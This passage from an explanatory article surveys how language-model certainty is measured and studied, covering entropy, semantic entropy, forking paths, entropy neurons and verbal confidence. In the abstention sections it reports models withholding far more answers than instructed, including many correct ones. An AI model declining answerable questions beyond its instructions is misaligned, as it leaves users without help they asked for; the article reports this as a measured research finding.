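| Log-probability of the chosen token | log p(chosen) | −1.32 for "big" | How the rest is divided |
| Margin | p₁ − p₂ | 0.05 | Everything below second place |
| Logit gap | log(p₁ / p₂) | 0.19 | Everything below second place |
| Entropy | −Σ p log p | 1.80 | Which token has which probability |
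| Self-certainty | −(1/V) Σ log(V·p) | 0.22 | Which token has which probability |

An entropy of 1.80 bits is about that of an even choice among 3.5 tokens. The log-probability depends on which token the software draws. If it draws "small", the log-probability is −3.32, but the distribution and its entropy do not change.

The log-odds between two tokens is also called the logit gap. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) mainly uses the gap between the most likely token and the twentieth most likely.

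Self-certainty measures how far the model's distribution is from uniform. In *TERMINATOR*, Nagle, Saydaliev and colleagues (2026) describe it as the KL divergence between the two distributions, a standard measure of how much they differ. In practice, they and Zhou and colleagues average −log p over only the 20 most likely tokens.

Entropy weights each token by its probability, while self-certainty gives all tokens equal weight. The two can therefore rank distributions in opposite orders:

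| Four probabilities | Entropy | Self-certainty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.24 | 2.99 |
| 0.50, 0.4999, 0.00005, 0.00005 | 1.00 | 5.64 |

The distribution with 97% on one token is more certain when measured by entropy, but the one split almost evenly between two tokens has higher self-certainty because its other two tokens have extremely low probabilities.

None of these formulas accounts for what the words mean. If we group "big", "large" and "huge" together, the elephant distribution becomes 0.90 and 0.10, and its entropy falls from 1.80 to 0.47 bits. Most of the uncertainty is therefore about which word to use, rather than whether elephants are small. The relevant figure depends on the task. In completing a famous quotation, "big" and "large" are different answers, so 1.80 bits is the better figure.

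A model's certainty about a word can also differ greatly from the probability of the event the word describes. Toney-Wails and Wails (2025), in *Certain but not Probable?*, asked GPT-4.1 to flip a coin. It answered "Heads" every time, with a probability of almost 1 and an entropy of 0.0002 bits, compared with 1 bit for a real coin. Asking for a fair coin lowered the probability only to 0.999. When asked to roll a die, GPT-4.1 always answered 4, with an average probability of 0.96. The low entropy correctly describes what the model will write, but interpreting it as a belief about coins would be a mistake.

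### What is lost when only the top tokens are visible

Calculating entropy takes the probability of every token, and commercial interfaces return only a few. In 2025, according to Toney-Wails and Wails, OpenAI and DeepSeek returned at most the 20 most likely tokens at each position. Analysts deal with the missing probability in different ways. Suppose an interface showed only "big" and "large" from the elephant example:

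| Treatment of the missing 0.25 | Entropy |
|---|---|
| None needed, all four words visible | 1.80 |
| Count it as one extra token, "other" | 1.56 |
| Leave it out | 1.06 |
| Leave it out and rescale the visible tokens to sum to 1 | 1.00 |

Toney-Wails and Wails add the extra token, Zhou and colleagues leave out the missing probability, and *Functional Entropy* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) rescales the probabilities. These differences make entropies from different papers hard to compare, even for the same model.

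Grouping the missing tokens into one "other" token always makes the entropy too low, unless only one token is missing. The shortfall is the missing probability times the entropy within the missing part. If 10% of the probability is spread evenly over 1,000 missing tokens, the shortfall is 0.1 × log₂ 1,000, or about 1 bit. With 20 visible tokens and one "other", the measured entropy at a single position also cannot exceed log₂ 21, about 4.4 bits. A model that drew evenly from a pack of 52 cards, with each card a single token, would have an entropy of 5.7 bits, so it would look more certain than it is.

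Log-odds are less affected, because they need only the probabilities of two tokens. But if one of the two ranks below the top twenty, the interface doesn't show it, and the analyst knows only that its probability is no higher than that of the twentieth.

### Which providers return log-probabilities?

The most capable closed models mostly no longer return log-probabilities. OpenAI's developer guide *Using GPT-6* says to remove the log-probability settings from any request unless reasoning effort is "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't offer that setting, while GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do. Access has also been unreliable. In the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, users reported that several GPT-5 models returned the log-probability of the chosen token, but often failed with a server error on requests for two or more alternatives.

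Google introduced log-probabilities for Gemini on its Vertex AI platform in July 2025. Later, users in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* posted an error message stating that Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro did not support them. A forum reply to J_Kvt in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* says this is intentional for all 3.X models, but the reply is not official documentation. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* states that the compatibility interface for Claude ignores requests for log-probabilities and always leaves the field for them in the response empty.

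Anyone who runs a model with downloadable weights can read every logit, which is one reason so much of the research on certainty uses small open models. With the leading closed models, outsiders usually have to ask the same question repeatedly or ask the model to state its confidence in words. They often can't set the temperature. OpenAI's guide says to also remove that setting when a GPT-6 model reasons, and recent Claude models reject values below 1 through the compatibility interface.

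Log-probabilities describe a model's output by showing how close the alternative words were. They don't show what in the prompt or the layers made one word more likely, so *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) claims too much when it presents Google's log-probabilities feature as a way to "see why the Gemini model chose one word over another".

### From tokens to whole answers

A model's probability for an answer of L tokens is the product of the token probabilities p₁ to p_L, where the subscript now gives the position in the answer. Four common scores combine these probabilities:

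- Summed log-probability: Σ log p_j, the logarithm of the product.
- Length-normalised probability: the product to the power 1/L, which is the geometric mean of the token probabilities.
- Perplexity: 1 divided by that geometric mean. A perplexity of 2 is what a model would get if every token had a probability of one half.
- Minimum token probability: the smallest p_j.

The length of an answer distorts most measures of certainty. Suppose we ask a model where the Louvre is, and it answers either "Paris" or "The museum you are asking about is located in Paris". Assume each word is one token. "Paris" has a probability of 0.60 in both answers, and each of the nine other words in the longer answer has a probability of 0.99.

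| Score | "Paris" | Ten-word sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Length-normalised probability | 0.60 | 0.94 |
| Perplexity | 1.67 | 1.06 |
| Minimum token probability | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The model's uncertainty about the city is the same in both cases. The plain product falls with every extra word, and would reach 0.22 with 99 words of padding. Normalising for length overcorrects, because the nine easy words outweigh the difficult one.

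The minimum gives the right result here, but it can also reflect an unusual choice of words. If the answer began with "Situated", at a probability of 0.05, the minimum would be 0.05 however high the probability of "Paris". Bouchard and colleagues compared such scores on Python programming problems by measuring the chance that a correct program scores higher than an incorrect one, which is 0.5 for guessing. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, this chance was 0.58 with sequence probability and 0.76 with minimum token probability. For GPT-4o, sequence probability was slightly better, at 0.73 against 0.71.

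A score can also understate the model's certainty when the same answer can be worded in several ways. Suppose the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.50, "It's Paris" 0.30 and "The Louvre is in Paris" 0.15. It names Paris 95% of the time, but no single wording has a probability above 0.50. A score that uses only the tokens of one wording can't correct for this, because it leaves out the probability of the others.

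Average certainty also depends on the kinds of token in the answer. Zhou and colleagues measured certainty in five reasoning models on mathematics and science questions. On all four measures, punctuation, formatting, mathematical symbols and digits had higher average certainty than ordinary words. When a word was split into several tokens, the later pieces had higher average certainty than the first, probably because the first piece mostly determines the word. An answer with many formulas or long words can therefore look more certain for reasons unrelated to its content. Excluding the later pieces did not consistently make the scores better predictors of correctness.

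### Sampling several answers

Another approach is to let the model answer several times and see how much the answers vary. The simplest version needs no log-probabilities:

1. Ask the same question several times, at a temperature above zero.
2. Extract the final answer from each response.
3. Calculate the share of responses that give the most common answer, or that agree with one chosen response.

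This works well when answers are short and have a standard form, such as a number or an option letter. Semantic entropy extends it to free text by grouping answers that mean the same thing. Bouchard and colleagues trace the method to Kuhn and colleagues (2023) and Farquhar and colleagues (2024). It keeps step 1 and replaces the others:

1. Compare the answers in pairs with a natural language inference model, which judges whether one text implies another. Two answers belong together if each implies the other.
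2. Add up the probability of each group, either by counting its answers or by summing their sequence probabilities.
3. Calculate the entropy over the groups.

For example, ten responses to "Who directed Fight Club?" might be "David Fincher" four times, "Fincher" three times, "It was David Fincher" once and "Steven Soderbergh" twice. The entropy over the exact wordings is 1.85 bits. Grouping the responses by meaning gives probabilities of 0.8 for Fincher and 0.2 for Soderbergh, and the entropy falls to 0.72 bits. The second figure is much more useful to someone asking the question because it measures uncertainty about the director, not the wording.

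Ten samples give only a rough estimate, however. An answer with a true probability of 5% has a 60% chance of not appearing in any of them. Low entropy also doesn't mean that an answer is correct, since a model that always gives the same wrong answer to a question has an entropy of zero.

Kuhn and colleagues tested semantic entropy on two question-answering datasets with OPT, a family of open models similar to GPT. According to Toney-Wails and Wails, it outperformed the baseline measures. However, the method depends heavily on the model that judges equivalence. Bouchard and colleagues tried it on 1,711 programming problems in Python, Java and SQL with five language models, drawing ten samples for each problem. The inference models used to judge equivalence could not distinguish programs that did different things, so most responses ended up in a single group. Grouping nearly all responses together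 results in high measured certainty for almost every problem.

They replaced the inference model with a language model that judged whether two programs would give the same output for every valid input. When they ran the code to check, 93 to 97% of the pairs labeled equivalent were equivalent. With this change, a correct Python program had a 0.83 to 0.86 chance of scoring higher than an incorrect one, depending on the model, compared with 0.80 for the best score based on token probabilities. The entropy formula is the same as with the inference model, so the improvement over that version comes entirely from better grouping.

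### Entropy with a similarity matrix

Grouping is all or nothing, but meanings are often only partly alike. An alternative is to give each pair of tokens or answers a similarity between 0 and 1 and put these numbers into a matrix Z, with 1 for each item's similarity to itself. The entropy then becomes

H_Z = −Σ pᵢ log (Zp)ᵢ

where (Zp)ᵢ is the probability of item i plus the probability of every other item, weighted by its similarity to i. If all the other similarities are 0, (Zp)ᵢ is just pᵢ, and the formula gives ordinary entropy. If "big", "large" and "huge" have a similarity of 1 with each other and 0 with "small", then (Zp)ᵢ is 0.90 for each of the three and 0.10 for "small", which gives the grouped entropy of 0.47 bits.

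Now suppose the three synonyms have an intermediate similarity of 0.8 with each other. For "big", (Zp)ᵢ is 0.40 + 0.8 × 0.50 = 0.80. The same calculation gives 0.79 for "large" and 0.75 for "huge". The total is 0.64 bits, slightly above the grouped value because some uncertainty about the choice of synonym still counts.

The cosine similarities of token embeddings are easy to compute and involve no judgement about meaning, but using them to fill Z can make a model seem too certain, because opposites such as "big" and "small" often have similar embeddings. If "small" also has a similarity of 0.8 with the other three words, the entropy falls to 0.21 bits. This is lower than if we had merged the synonyms by hand, even though the model still has a 10% chance of saying the opposite.

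The error grows when opposites compete directly. Here are three distributions over "big" and "small", all with the same assumed similarity of 0.8:

| P("big") | P("small") | Ordinary entropy | Entropy with Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.47 | 0.05 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.15 |

In the last row, the model rates opposite answers as about equally likely, but the score is close to zero. A user who relied on the score would miss the kind of uncertainty that matters most.

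Cosines in real models cause other problems. In Qwen3-8B, the average token's nearest neighbour has a cosine of only 0.23. If the three synonyms had that similarity to each other and "small" had none to them, the entropy would be 1.33 bits, so most of the difference in wording would still count towards the score. In older models, cosines can be too high. If every pair of tokens had GPT-2-medium's average cosine of 0.31, (Zp)ᵢ could never fall below 0.31, so the entropy could never exceed 1.69 bits, even for a uniform distribution over GPT-2's 50,257 tokens, which has an ordinary entropy of 15.6 bits. Cosines can also be negative, which may make (Zp)ᵢ zero or negative and leave its logarithm undefined. They also depend on conventions such as whether the analyst folds in the gain, so the same output distribution could get different entropies.

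A better source for Z is a judgement about the answers in context, such as the equivalence checks Bouchard and colleagues used. These judgements can also be wrong, but researchers can test them on examples from the task.

### Which tokens decide the final answer?

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and their certainty can change a lot as they do. Nagle and colleagues aligned 3,200 reasoning texts at the point where the model's final answer first appeared. On average, token confidence rose sharply at that point. The rise was hard to see in a single text, and finding the point required already knowing the final answer.

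The certainty of the last token can be especially misleading. Once a model has written "The current year is 2021", it may be almost certain to name Queen Elizabeth as the British head of state. The probability of her name doesn't reflect how likely the model was to write 2024 instead.

Forking paths analysis measures this hidden uncertainty. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, applied it to GPT-3.5 as follows:

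1. Generate one answer, the base path, and record the likely alternatives at every position.
2. At each position, take every token with a probability of at least 5%, attach it to the text so far, and let the model complete the answer 30 times.
3. Use another language model to extract the final answer from each completion.
4. Combine the results into an outcome distribution for that position, with each completion weighted by its probability.
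5. Look for positions where the outcome distribution changes abruptly.

In the example about the year, suppose "2021" has a probability of 0.6 and "2024" has 0.4. If 90% of completions after "2021" name Queen Elizabeth, and 5% of those after "2024" do, her share of the outcome distribution is 0.6 × 0.90 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.56. Once the model has written "2021", her share rises to 0.90.

Forking paths analysis looks for tokens where a different choice would change the final answer, and these are not necessarily the tokens with high entropy. A model can be split evenly between "big" and "large", which gives high entropy, even though the choice has no effect on its final answer. The analysis intervenes by replacing a token and letting the model continue, so a large difference between the outcomes is good evidence that the token affects the final answer. It doesn't explain why the model made that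 token likely.

In one example, GPT-3.5 had to identify an actress from clues that included a birth date in 1972. The correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most likely outcome until the model wrote "Mia" at the 34th token. The outcome distribution then concentrated on Mia Sara, who was born in 1967. Measured this way, the model's confidence in that answer was about 40% at the first token and almost 100% at the last.

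Some forks were in less obvious places. In a mathematics problem about electricity, the most likely final answer depended on whether the model wrote an opening bracket or the word "by".

Bigelow and colleagues analysed around 30 questions for most tasks. They used a statistical model to detect abrupt changes along the base path. They also estimated a survival rate, the chance of reaching the end of the answer without drawing a token that would greatly change the outcome distribution:

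| Task | Answers with an abrupt change | Average survival rate |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking a coin flip | 0% | 0.20 |
| Joining the last letters of names | 63% | 0.30 |
| Algebra, multiple choice | 30% | 0.33 |
| School mathematics | 27% | 0.18 |
| General knowledge, multiple choice | 43% | 0.13 |
| Questions that combine several facts | 32% | 0.26 |
| Writing a story with one of two endings | 7% | 0.27 |

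The two columns measure different things, so the entries in the coin-flip row don't contradict each other. An answer can stay stable along the path the model took even if there were many points where a different token would have led to a different answer. Small risks also add up over a long text. With a 2% chance of drawing a forking token at each of 100 positions, only about 13% of answers would contain none.

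The method is expensive. Analysing one answer took about a million tokens, which cost about $2 with GPT-3.5 at the time. The method works through a commercial interface only if the interface returns probabilities for the alternatives or someone can estimate them.

### Real forks and sampling noise

With 30 completions, some of the movement in these curves is due to chance. If an answer's true probability is 0.5 and only one next token is likely, the estimate has a standard error of 0.09, so a jump of 0.1 between neighbouring tokens may be noise. With 1,000 completions, the standard error falls to 0.016.

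Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Forking Fast*, collected that much data at every token for two questions, and 200 completions per alternative for 100 multiple-choice questions. They used an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and a reasoning model of the same size. They resampled the reasoning model's texts at every sentence instead of every token because those texts are much longer. With more samples, the curves became smooth almost everywhere except at a few sharp forks. The noise shrank almost exactly in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size, as expected from random sampling.

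Some of the token-to-token fluctuation in GPT-3.5's uncertainty in the earlier results was therefore probably sampling noise. The large forks are harder to attribute to noise, because the collapse onto Mia Sara is far bigger than the noise from 30 samples, and sharp forks remained in the new data after the noise had gone.

*Forking Fast* also describes a method that needs fewer completions. It detects the abrupt changes, then smooths the estimates between them by averaging neighbouring positions. With 30 completions at every fourth token, this was as accurate as using 3.3 times as many completions without smoothing. But for the largest forks, smoothed estimates were slightly worse than raw ones. Resampling only every 16 tokens largely missed the forks. The tests covered short answers from two fairly small models, so it is still unclear how often much larger models fork over long texts.

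### Can hidden states replace the resampling?

If a model's hidden states already contain its outcome distribution, we might be able to estimate that distribution without generating millions of tokens. In *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025) investigated whether the hidden states of Llama-3.2 3B contain it.

The researchers trained a linear probe to predict the outcome distribution at each token from Llama's hidden state there. At the eighth layer, its error on held-out positions was 0.11, compared with 0.85 for always predicting the most common outcome. Some of this accuracy could come from the text alone, since anyone reading the reasoning can guess the outcome. To test this, the researchers trained another probe on the hidden states of a different model, Gemma-2 2B, for the same text, and its error was 0.19. So any competent reader could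 get most of the information from the text, and Llama's hidden states seem to add a little more.

The comparison has weaknesses. Gemma is smaller and might simply be worse at reading. The comparison used only ten examples. Neighbouring positions in a text also usually have similar outcomes, so held-out positions are easier to predict than new texts would be.

The researchers also tried to steer the model towards a chosen answer. They averaged the hidden states from 500 texts that ended in that answer, subtracted the average from 500 texts that didn't, and added the difference to the model's hidden states as it wrote. In a question about profit and loss, this could steer the model towards the correct answer until it wrote "loss" at token 114. The outcome distribution collapsed at that token, and steering almost never worked afterwards.

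Across token positions, the success of steering towards an answer correlated with that answer's original probability (0.57, on logarithmic scales). Zur and colleagues conclude that a model is easiest to steer while its answer is still uncertain. That is plausible, but the steering analysis covered only four examples. The word "loss" also stays in the text that the model reads, so a failure to steer after it may reflect the difficulty of contradicting that text as much as any commitment to an answer in the hidden states.

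## Where does certainty arise inside the model, and does the model use it?

Raising the temperature flattens a model's output distribution but keeps the tokens in the same order. Researchers have found that some models learn to do nearly the same thing internally, using neurons in the last layer that hardly favour one token over another. Testing whether a model's certainty affects its behaviour, such as whether it declines to answer a question, requires separate experiments.

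### Flattening the distribution through normalisation

The final normalisation gives the last hidden state a fixed length, so when a component adds a long vector to that state, everything else in it shrinks. The added vector usually also changes the ranking of tokens, because it has a different dot product with each output embedding. But if it points in a direction along which all output embeddings are close to zero, it only shrinks the rest.

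To see this in the invented model, give every vector a third entry, which is 0 in all the output embeddings. The state after the pet sentence is now (2, 1, 0), with length √5, and we can assume that normalisation always restores that length. Suppose a neuron adds (0, 0, √15). The state becomes twice as long, so normalisation halves every entry:

| | State after normalisation | Logits of cat, kitten, car | Probabilities | Entropy |
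|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the neuron | (2, 1, 0) | 3, 2.8, 1 | 0.51, 0.42, 0.07 | 1.29 bits |
| With the neuron | (1, 0.5, 1.94) | 1.5, 1.4, 0.5 | 0.44, 0.40, 0.16 | 1.48 bits |

The new probabilities are the same as at a temperature of 2. Direct logit attribution would miss this effect completely because it holds the normalisation scale fixed, and the neuron's vector has a dot product of zero with every output embedding.

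### Entropy neurons

A neuron is one entry in the intermediate vector of a feed-forward step. It adds its own fixed output vector to the hidden state, scaled by its activation. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024) studies entropy neurons, which have long output vectors but little direct effect on the logits. Weight decay penalises long vectors, so training would be unlikely to preserve these neurons if they did nothing.

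In GPT-2 Small, the hidden state has 768 entries, and the output embeddings have almost no component along about a dozen directions in that space. The entropy neurons write almost entirely into those directions. To test whether they act through the normalisation, the researchers fixed one neuron at a time to its average activation and measured the change in prediction error over 25,600 tokens of web text. They then repeated the test with the normalisation's scale held at its original value. Holding the scale fixed made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons, but for six entropy neurons it removed a substantial part of the effect, and in some cases most of it.

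Normalisation accounts for about 80% of these neurons' effect in GPT-2, Llama 2 7B and Phi-2, but only about 40% in Pythia and Gemma. Stolfo and colleagues suspect that differences in architecture and training explain the gap. They found that dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of the network, increases the number of ignored directions.

Flattening the distribution is useful because training penalizes confident mistakes very heavily. In one web text, GPT-2 Small read "Mes" and confidently but wrongly predicted "otherapy". Its strongest entropy neuron was active at that point and reduced the penalty. The same neuron slightly increases the penalty when GPT-2's prediction is right, so it works as a hedge.

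The clearest experiment used repeated text. The researchers took 100 tokens, repeated them once, and measured GPT-2 Small's certainty during the repetition, when the next token is easy to predict. Capping the strongest entropy neuron at its average activation from the first pass cut the entropy by up to 70%, so the neuron had been keeping GPT-2 less certain than it would otherwise have been. (Entropy is already low in repeated text, so the change in bits is smaller than 70% might suggest.)

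They also traced what activates the neuron. Induction heads are attention components that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict whatever followed it. Disabling the three strongest induction heads brought the neuron's activity close to its level on the first pass. This gives a causal chain from repetition in the prompt to a flatter output, with each link tested by a separate intervention. The evidence covers one small model and one kind of text, and the researchers expect models to have other ways of regulating certainty.

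### Token frequency neurons

When a language model is uncertain about the next token, its prediction can rely on how common each token is. Stolfo and colleagues checked this in a 410-million-parameter Pythia model, whose training text is public. The higher the entropy of the model's output distribution, the closer that distribution was to the token frequencies in the training text.

They then found neurons that change the logit of each token v by roughly

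c × log(frequency of v)

where c depends on how active the neuron is. Unlike an entropy neuron, such a neuron affects common and rare tokens differently, so it can change the ranking when two tokens are close. Suppose "cat" is ten times as common as "kitten" and c is −0.1. The log-odds of "cat" against "kitten" fall by 0.23, which is enough to put "kitten" ahead after the pet sentence, where they were 0.2.

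To identify these neurons, the researchers fixed each neuron's activation at its average, then cancelled the resulting change along the frequency direction. If this removed most of the effect on prediction error, the neuron had been affecting predictions mainly through that direction. They found such neurons in GPT-2 Small and in two sizes of Pythia.

One neuron in Pythia suppresses common tokens and promotes rare ones, yet it brings the output closer to the overall frequencies of tokens in text. Stolfo and colleagues infer that, without this neuron, Pythia would favour common tokens more than their frequency justifies.

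### Does the path of the hidden states affect entropy?

Another proposed source of certainty lies in the middle layers. At a given layer, a model's hidden state changes with each token it reads, so its successive states form a path. If this path is fairly straight, the next point should be easier to extrapolate. King, Fedorenko and Hosseini (2026), in *Representational Curvature Modulates Behavioral Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, measured how sharply the path bends and compared this with the entropy of the next token. If x₁, x₂ and x₃ are the hidden states at three successive tokens, the curvature is the angle between x₂ − x₁ and x₃ − x₂, which they averaged over three recent positions.

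In GPT-2 XL and Pythia-2.8B, higher curvature was associated with higher entropy, most clearly in the middle layers. But the correlation peaked at about 0.15, which accounts for only around 2% of the variation. In Pythia, the relationship was weak at the start of training and strengthened sharply about 0.7% of the way through.

To go beyond correlation, King and colleagues nudged the hidden state at one token in 300 ways and recorded how curvature and entropy changed. When the nudges followed the directions in which the path had been moving, entropy reliably rose with curvature. King and colleagues found no reliable relationship for nudges in random directions or in the directions of greatest overall variation, even after adjusting for how much the curvature changed.

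This is causal evidence that moving the hidden state in certain directions affects entropy, but weaker evidence that curvature itself does. If curvature were the cause, changing it should affect entropy whichever direction the state is moved. The later layers may instead depend on the state's position along the path, and curvature changes along with that position.

King and colleagues also trained small GPT-2 models with a penalty on curvature. Entropy fell slightly on all three test datasets, and prediction error changed little. Rewarding curvature raised entropy slightly on two of the three. The comparison included only sentences whose curvature had changed in the intended direction.

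### Does certainty guide behaviour?

A certainty signal could predict errors without having any influence on what the model does. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested for an influence by giving models a chance not to answer. They used 1,000 factual multiple-choice questions and ran the experiment in four phases:

1. The model chooses one of four answers. The researchers record the probability of its choice, after dividing the logits by a constant so that probabilities match accuracy as well as possible.
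2. The same questions return with a fifth option, to abstain.
3. The researchers change the hidden states to raise or lower confidence.
4. The prompt tells the model to abstain if its confidence is below a stated threshold.

GPT-4o answered 63.7% of questions correctly in the first phase. When it could abstain, it did so on 56.6% of questions and answered 69.1% of the rest correctly. When its first-phase confidence was 10 percentage points higher, it was about 12 points less likely to abstain. The effect of confidence was about ten times as large as that of question difficulty or any other measured factor, but most of the variation in abstention remained unexplained.

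The third phase used Gemma 3 27B because its hidden states are accessible. The researchers took the average hidden state for 25 high-confidence questions and subtracted the average for 25 low-confidence ones. They then added or subtracted this difference while Gemma worked on 500 other questions. Gemma abstained on 28.2% of questions without any push, 66.5% with the strongest push towards low confidence, and 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence. In a statistical analysis, a shift in confidence from abstaining to the real answers accounted for 67.1% of the effect, and a change in how readily Gemma abstained at a given level of confidence accounted for 26.2%.

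In this phase, the researchers defined confidence as the probability of the best answer minus the probability of option five, the abstain option. They chose the 50 questions by this measure, so the resulting direction partly represents "do not choose option five". The 67.1% has a similar weakness, because the measured shift in confidence also includes the probability of option five. Gemma always gave its most probable option, so it abstained exactly when option five was ahead. The experiment clearly shows that this direction controls abstention. It is weaker evidence that confidence in the answer does. Showing that would require a direction taken from the first phase, when Gemma could not abstain.

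The fourth phase avoids this problem because it uses confidence from the first phase. GPT-4o's confidence and the stated threshold had similar effects on whether it abstained, but it was far more cautious than instructed. When its confidence was 80%, it abstained half the time at a threshold of about 46%.

The behaviour also depends on the prompt. Gemma rarely abstained with the original fourth-phase instructions, so Kumaran and colleagues had to reword them. They left out Llama 3.1 70B because it abstained on only 4% of questions in the second phase.

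### What do the answer logits measure?

If a model's log-odds between two answers predict whether it is right, they may reflect the evidence or some other preference that happens to correlate with being right. In *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish these possibilities with a method from neuroscience. The method assumes a decision variable, an internal quantity that sums up the evidence for one answer over the other. Its sign determines the answer, and its size shows how strong the evidence seems.

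In a typical task, a model receives two patches and picks the one with higher contrast. The researchers control the true difference in contrast and randomly vary details that shouldn't affect the answer. This variation acts as noise, so the decision variable is the true difference plus some error.

If the patches are very different, the noise must be large to produce a wrong answer, and it will usually be only just large enough. Errors on easy images should therefore have log-odds close to zero. As the images get easier, the size of the log-odds should rise for correct answers and fall for wrong ones.

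The results for Qwen2.5-VL 7B, a model that reads text and images, were as follows:

| Prediction | Simple images | Which city is larger? | Blurred scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger evidence for an answer makes the model choose it more often | Yes | Weakly | Not testable |
| Log-odds rise with the evidence | Yes | Yes | Not testable |
| At equal difficulty, larger log-odds go with more correct answers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
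| On wrong answers, log-odds shrink as the evidence gets stronger | Yes | Yes | No |

The pattern on wrong answers also appeared in almost every test of simple images with two Gemma models and Gemini Flash 3. In the city task, Qwen was right only 61.8% of the time, but its log-odds still behaved as predicted. The blurred scenes are harder to interpret because blur removes evidence without favouring either answer. Nobody knows what the decision variable should be in that case, so the missing pattern doesn't show whether the logits track one.

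In a follow-up on the contrast task, the researchers told the model to keep its answer only if it had at least a 60% chance of being right. The model withheld 87.7% of its answers, and 99.95% of those it kept were correct. The size of the log-odds was a better predictor of which answers it withheld than the difficulty of the image. But 91.2% of the withheld answers were also correct, so although the model was very good at picking its safest answers, it applied the 60% rule far too strictly. The researchers did not intervene on the logits in this test, so it shows only a correlation between the logits and abstention.

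### How a model produces a stated confidence

Many users can't see token probabilities, so they ask the model how sure it is. The model generates an answer such as "80%" or "almost certain", which may come from a different computation than the token probabilities. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) traced the computation behind these answers, mainly in Gemma 3 27B on trivia questions.

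The researchers tested whether Gemma computes its confidence when asked or stores it beforehand. The key position was the line break right after the answer, where the hidden state can't depend on the later request for a rating because tokens can't attend to later ones. When the researchers copied this state from a question with low stated confidence into one with high stated confidence, Gemma's rating fell. The reverse swap raised it. Swaps between questions with similar ratings had much less effect, and swaps at the next token had no comparable effect.

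Blocking attention from the position that produces the rating to the line break changed about 21% of ratings. Blocking its attention to the question and answer changed only about 10%, no more than in a control test. Gemma therefore seems to form an assessment right after its answer and retrieve it later, though the percentages are modest and the information may also take other routes.

The stored assessment contains more than a summary of token probabilities. Six measures based on the answer's log-probabilities explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the hidden state at the line break explained 38%. This comparison alone is weak evidence, because a hidden state with thousands of entries has an advantage over six numbers. But interventions at the position that produces the answer's first token had no effect on stated confidence. If stated confidence were a readout of the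 signals that produced the answer, these interventions should have changed it.

A model's stated confidence can therefore differ from the confidence measured by its token probabilities. In the abstention experiment, the correlation between the two was only about 0.3 to 0.4, and stated confidence was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Stated confidence still helped predict abstention in all four models, even after controlling for token probabilities. The two can also differ because a stated rating can apply to an answer in all its wordings, while the probability of a token sequence covers only one wording.

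### What inflates stated confidence?

In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of a model that make it state high confidence in wrong answers. They studied 3-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2, which answered factual questions and then rated their confidence from 0 to 99. For each wrong answer, they made a second prompt that contained the correct answer instead, and compared the model's internal activity on the two prompts. They measured the tendency towards high ratings as the average logit of high numbers minus the average logit of low numbers.

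The search for the responsible components used cases where the correct answer sharply lowered the model's confidence. Less than 0.6% of the connections between components carried most of the signal, and removing those connections reduced the signal by 74 to 79%. The most important components were in the middle and late layers and were largely the same across datasets.

Shifting the activity of ten components also brought stated confidence much closer to accuracy. On one set of questions, the average gap fell from 0.49 to 0.11 in Qwen and from 0.57 to 0.02 in Llama. If a model is usually wrong but always gives a confidence rating of 90, lowering its ratings is enough to close much of this gap, so the improvement doesn't show that the ratings better distinguish wrong answers from right ones.

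Zhao and colleagues conclude that these components respond to the answer the model has settled on, largely regardless of whether it is correct. This seems to conflict with the finding that Gemma assesses its answers. Both findings could be true if an early assessment makes some ratings higher than others and later components push all of them up. The studies used models of very different sizes, so this explanation would have to be tested within a single model.

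### Is a token probability a degree of belief?

Keeling and Street argue that researchers who attribute degrees of belief to models generally mean it literally, and that it is plausible that models have them. They also argue that the evidence is inconclusive and that current methods may not measure such beliefs correctly even if they exist.

The case for treating token probabilities as beliefs relies on one common view in philosophy, that a degree of belief is a state that responds to evidence and guides action, whatever it is made of. In the contrast and city tasks, the log-odds between answers responded to evidence in considerable detail. In the abstention tasks, confidence predicted whether models would answer, and the steering experiment gives some evidence that confidence influenced this choice.

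A token's probability may not reflect a belief about the world, as with GPT-4.1's near-certain "Heads". This objection is much weaker when each possible answer is a single token and the question has a correct answer, as in the experiments on abstention.

Even then, it is hard to defend an exact number as the model's belief. Matching GPT-4o's probabilities to its accuracy required dividing its logits by 4.1, which turns 99% into about 75% when there are two options. The rescaled probabilities also predicted abstention better than the original ones, so either figure could arguably be called the belief. The model's stated confidence is a third candidate, which often disagrees with both and relates to behaviour differently.

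The folded pattern of right and wrong answers can't show whether the log-odds express a probability of being right, because it would look the same if they measured only the strength of the evidence and ignored its reliability. Suppose a small difference in a clear image and a large difference in a noisy one produce the same log-odds. The model should be right equally often in both cases if the log-odds express a probability of being right, but should make more mistakes on the noisy image if they express only the apparent size of the difference. Kumaran and colleagues varied strength and reliability together, so their experiments can't show which interpretation is correct. Until someone varies them separately, it is safer to treat the log-odds as a ranking of how well the evidence supports each answer than as a degree of belief with a definite value.

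## Does high certainty mean that the answer is right?

A token's probability could help people decide which answers to trust, even if it is not a belief. A model's high-certainty answers are usually right more often than its low-certainty ones. How much more often depends on the model, the questions, and how researchers measure certainty.

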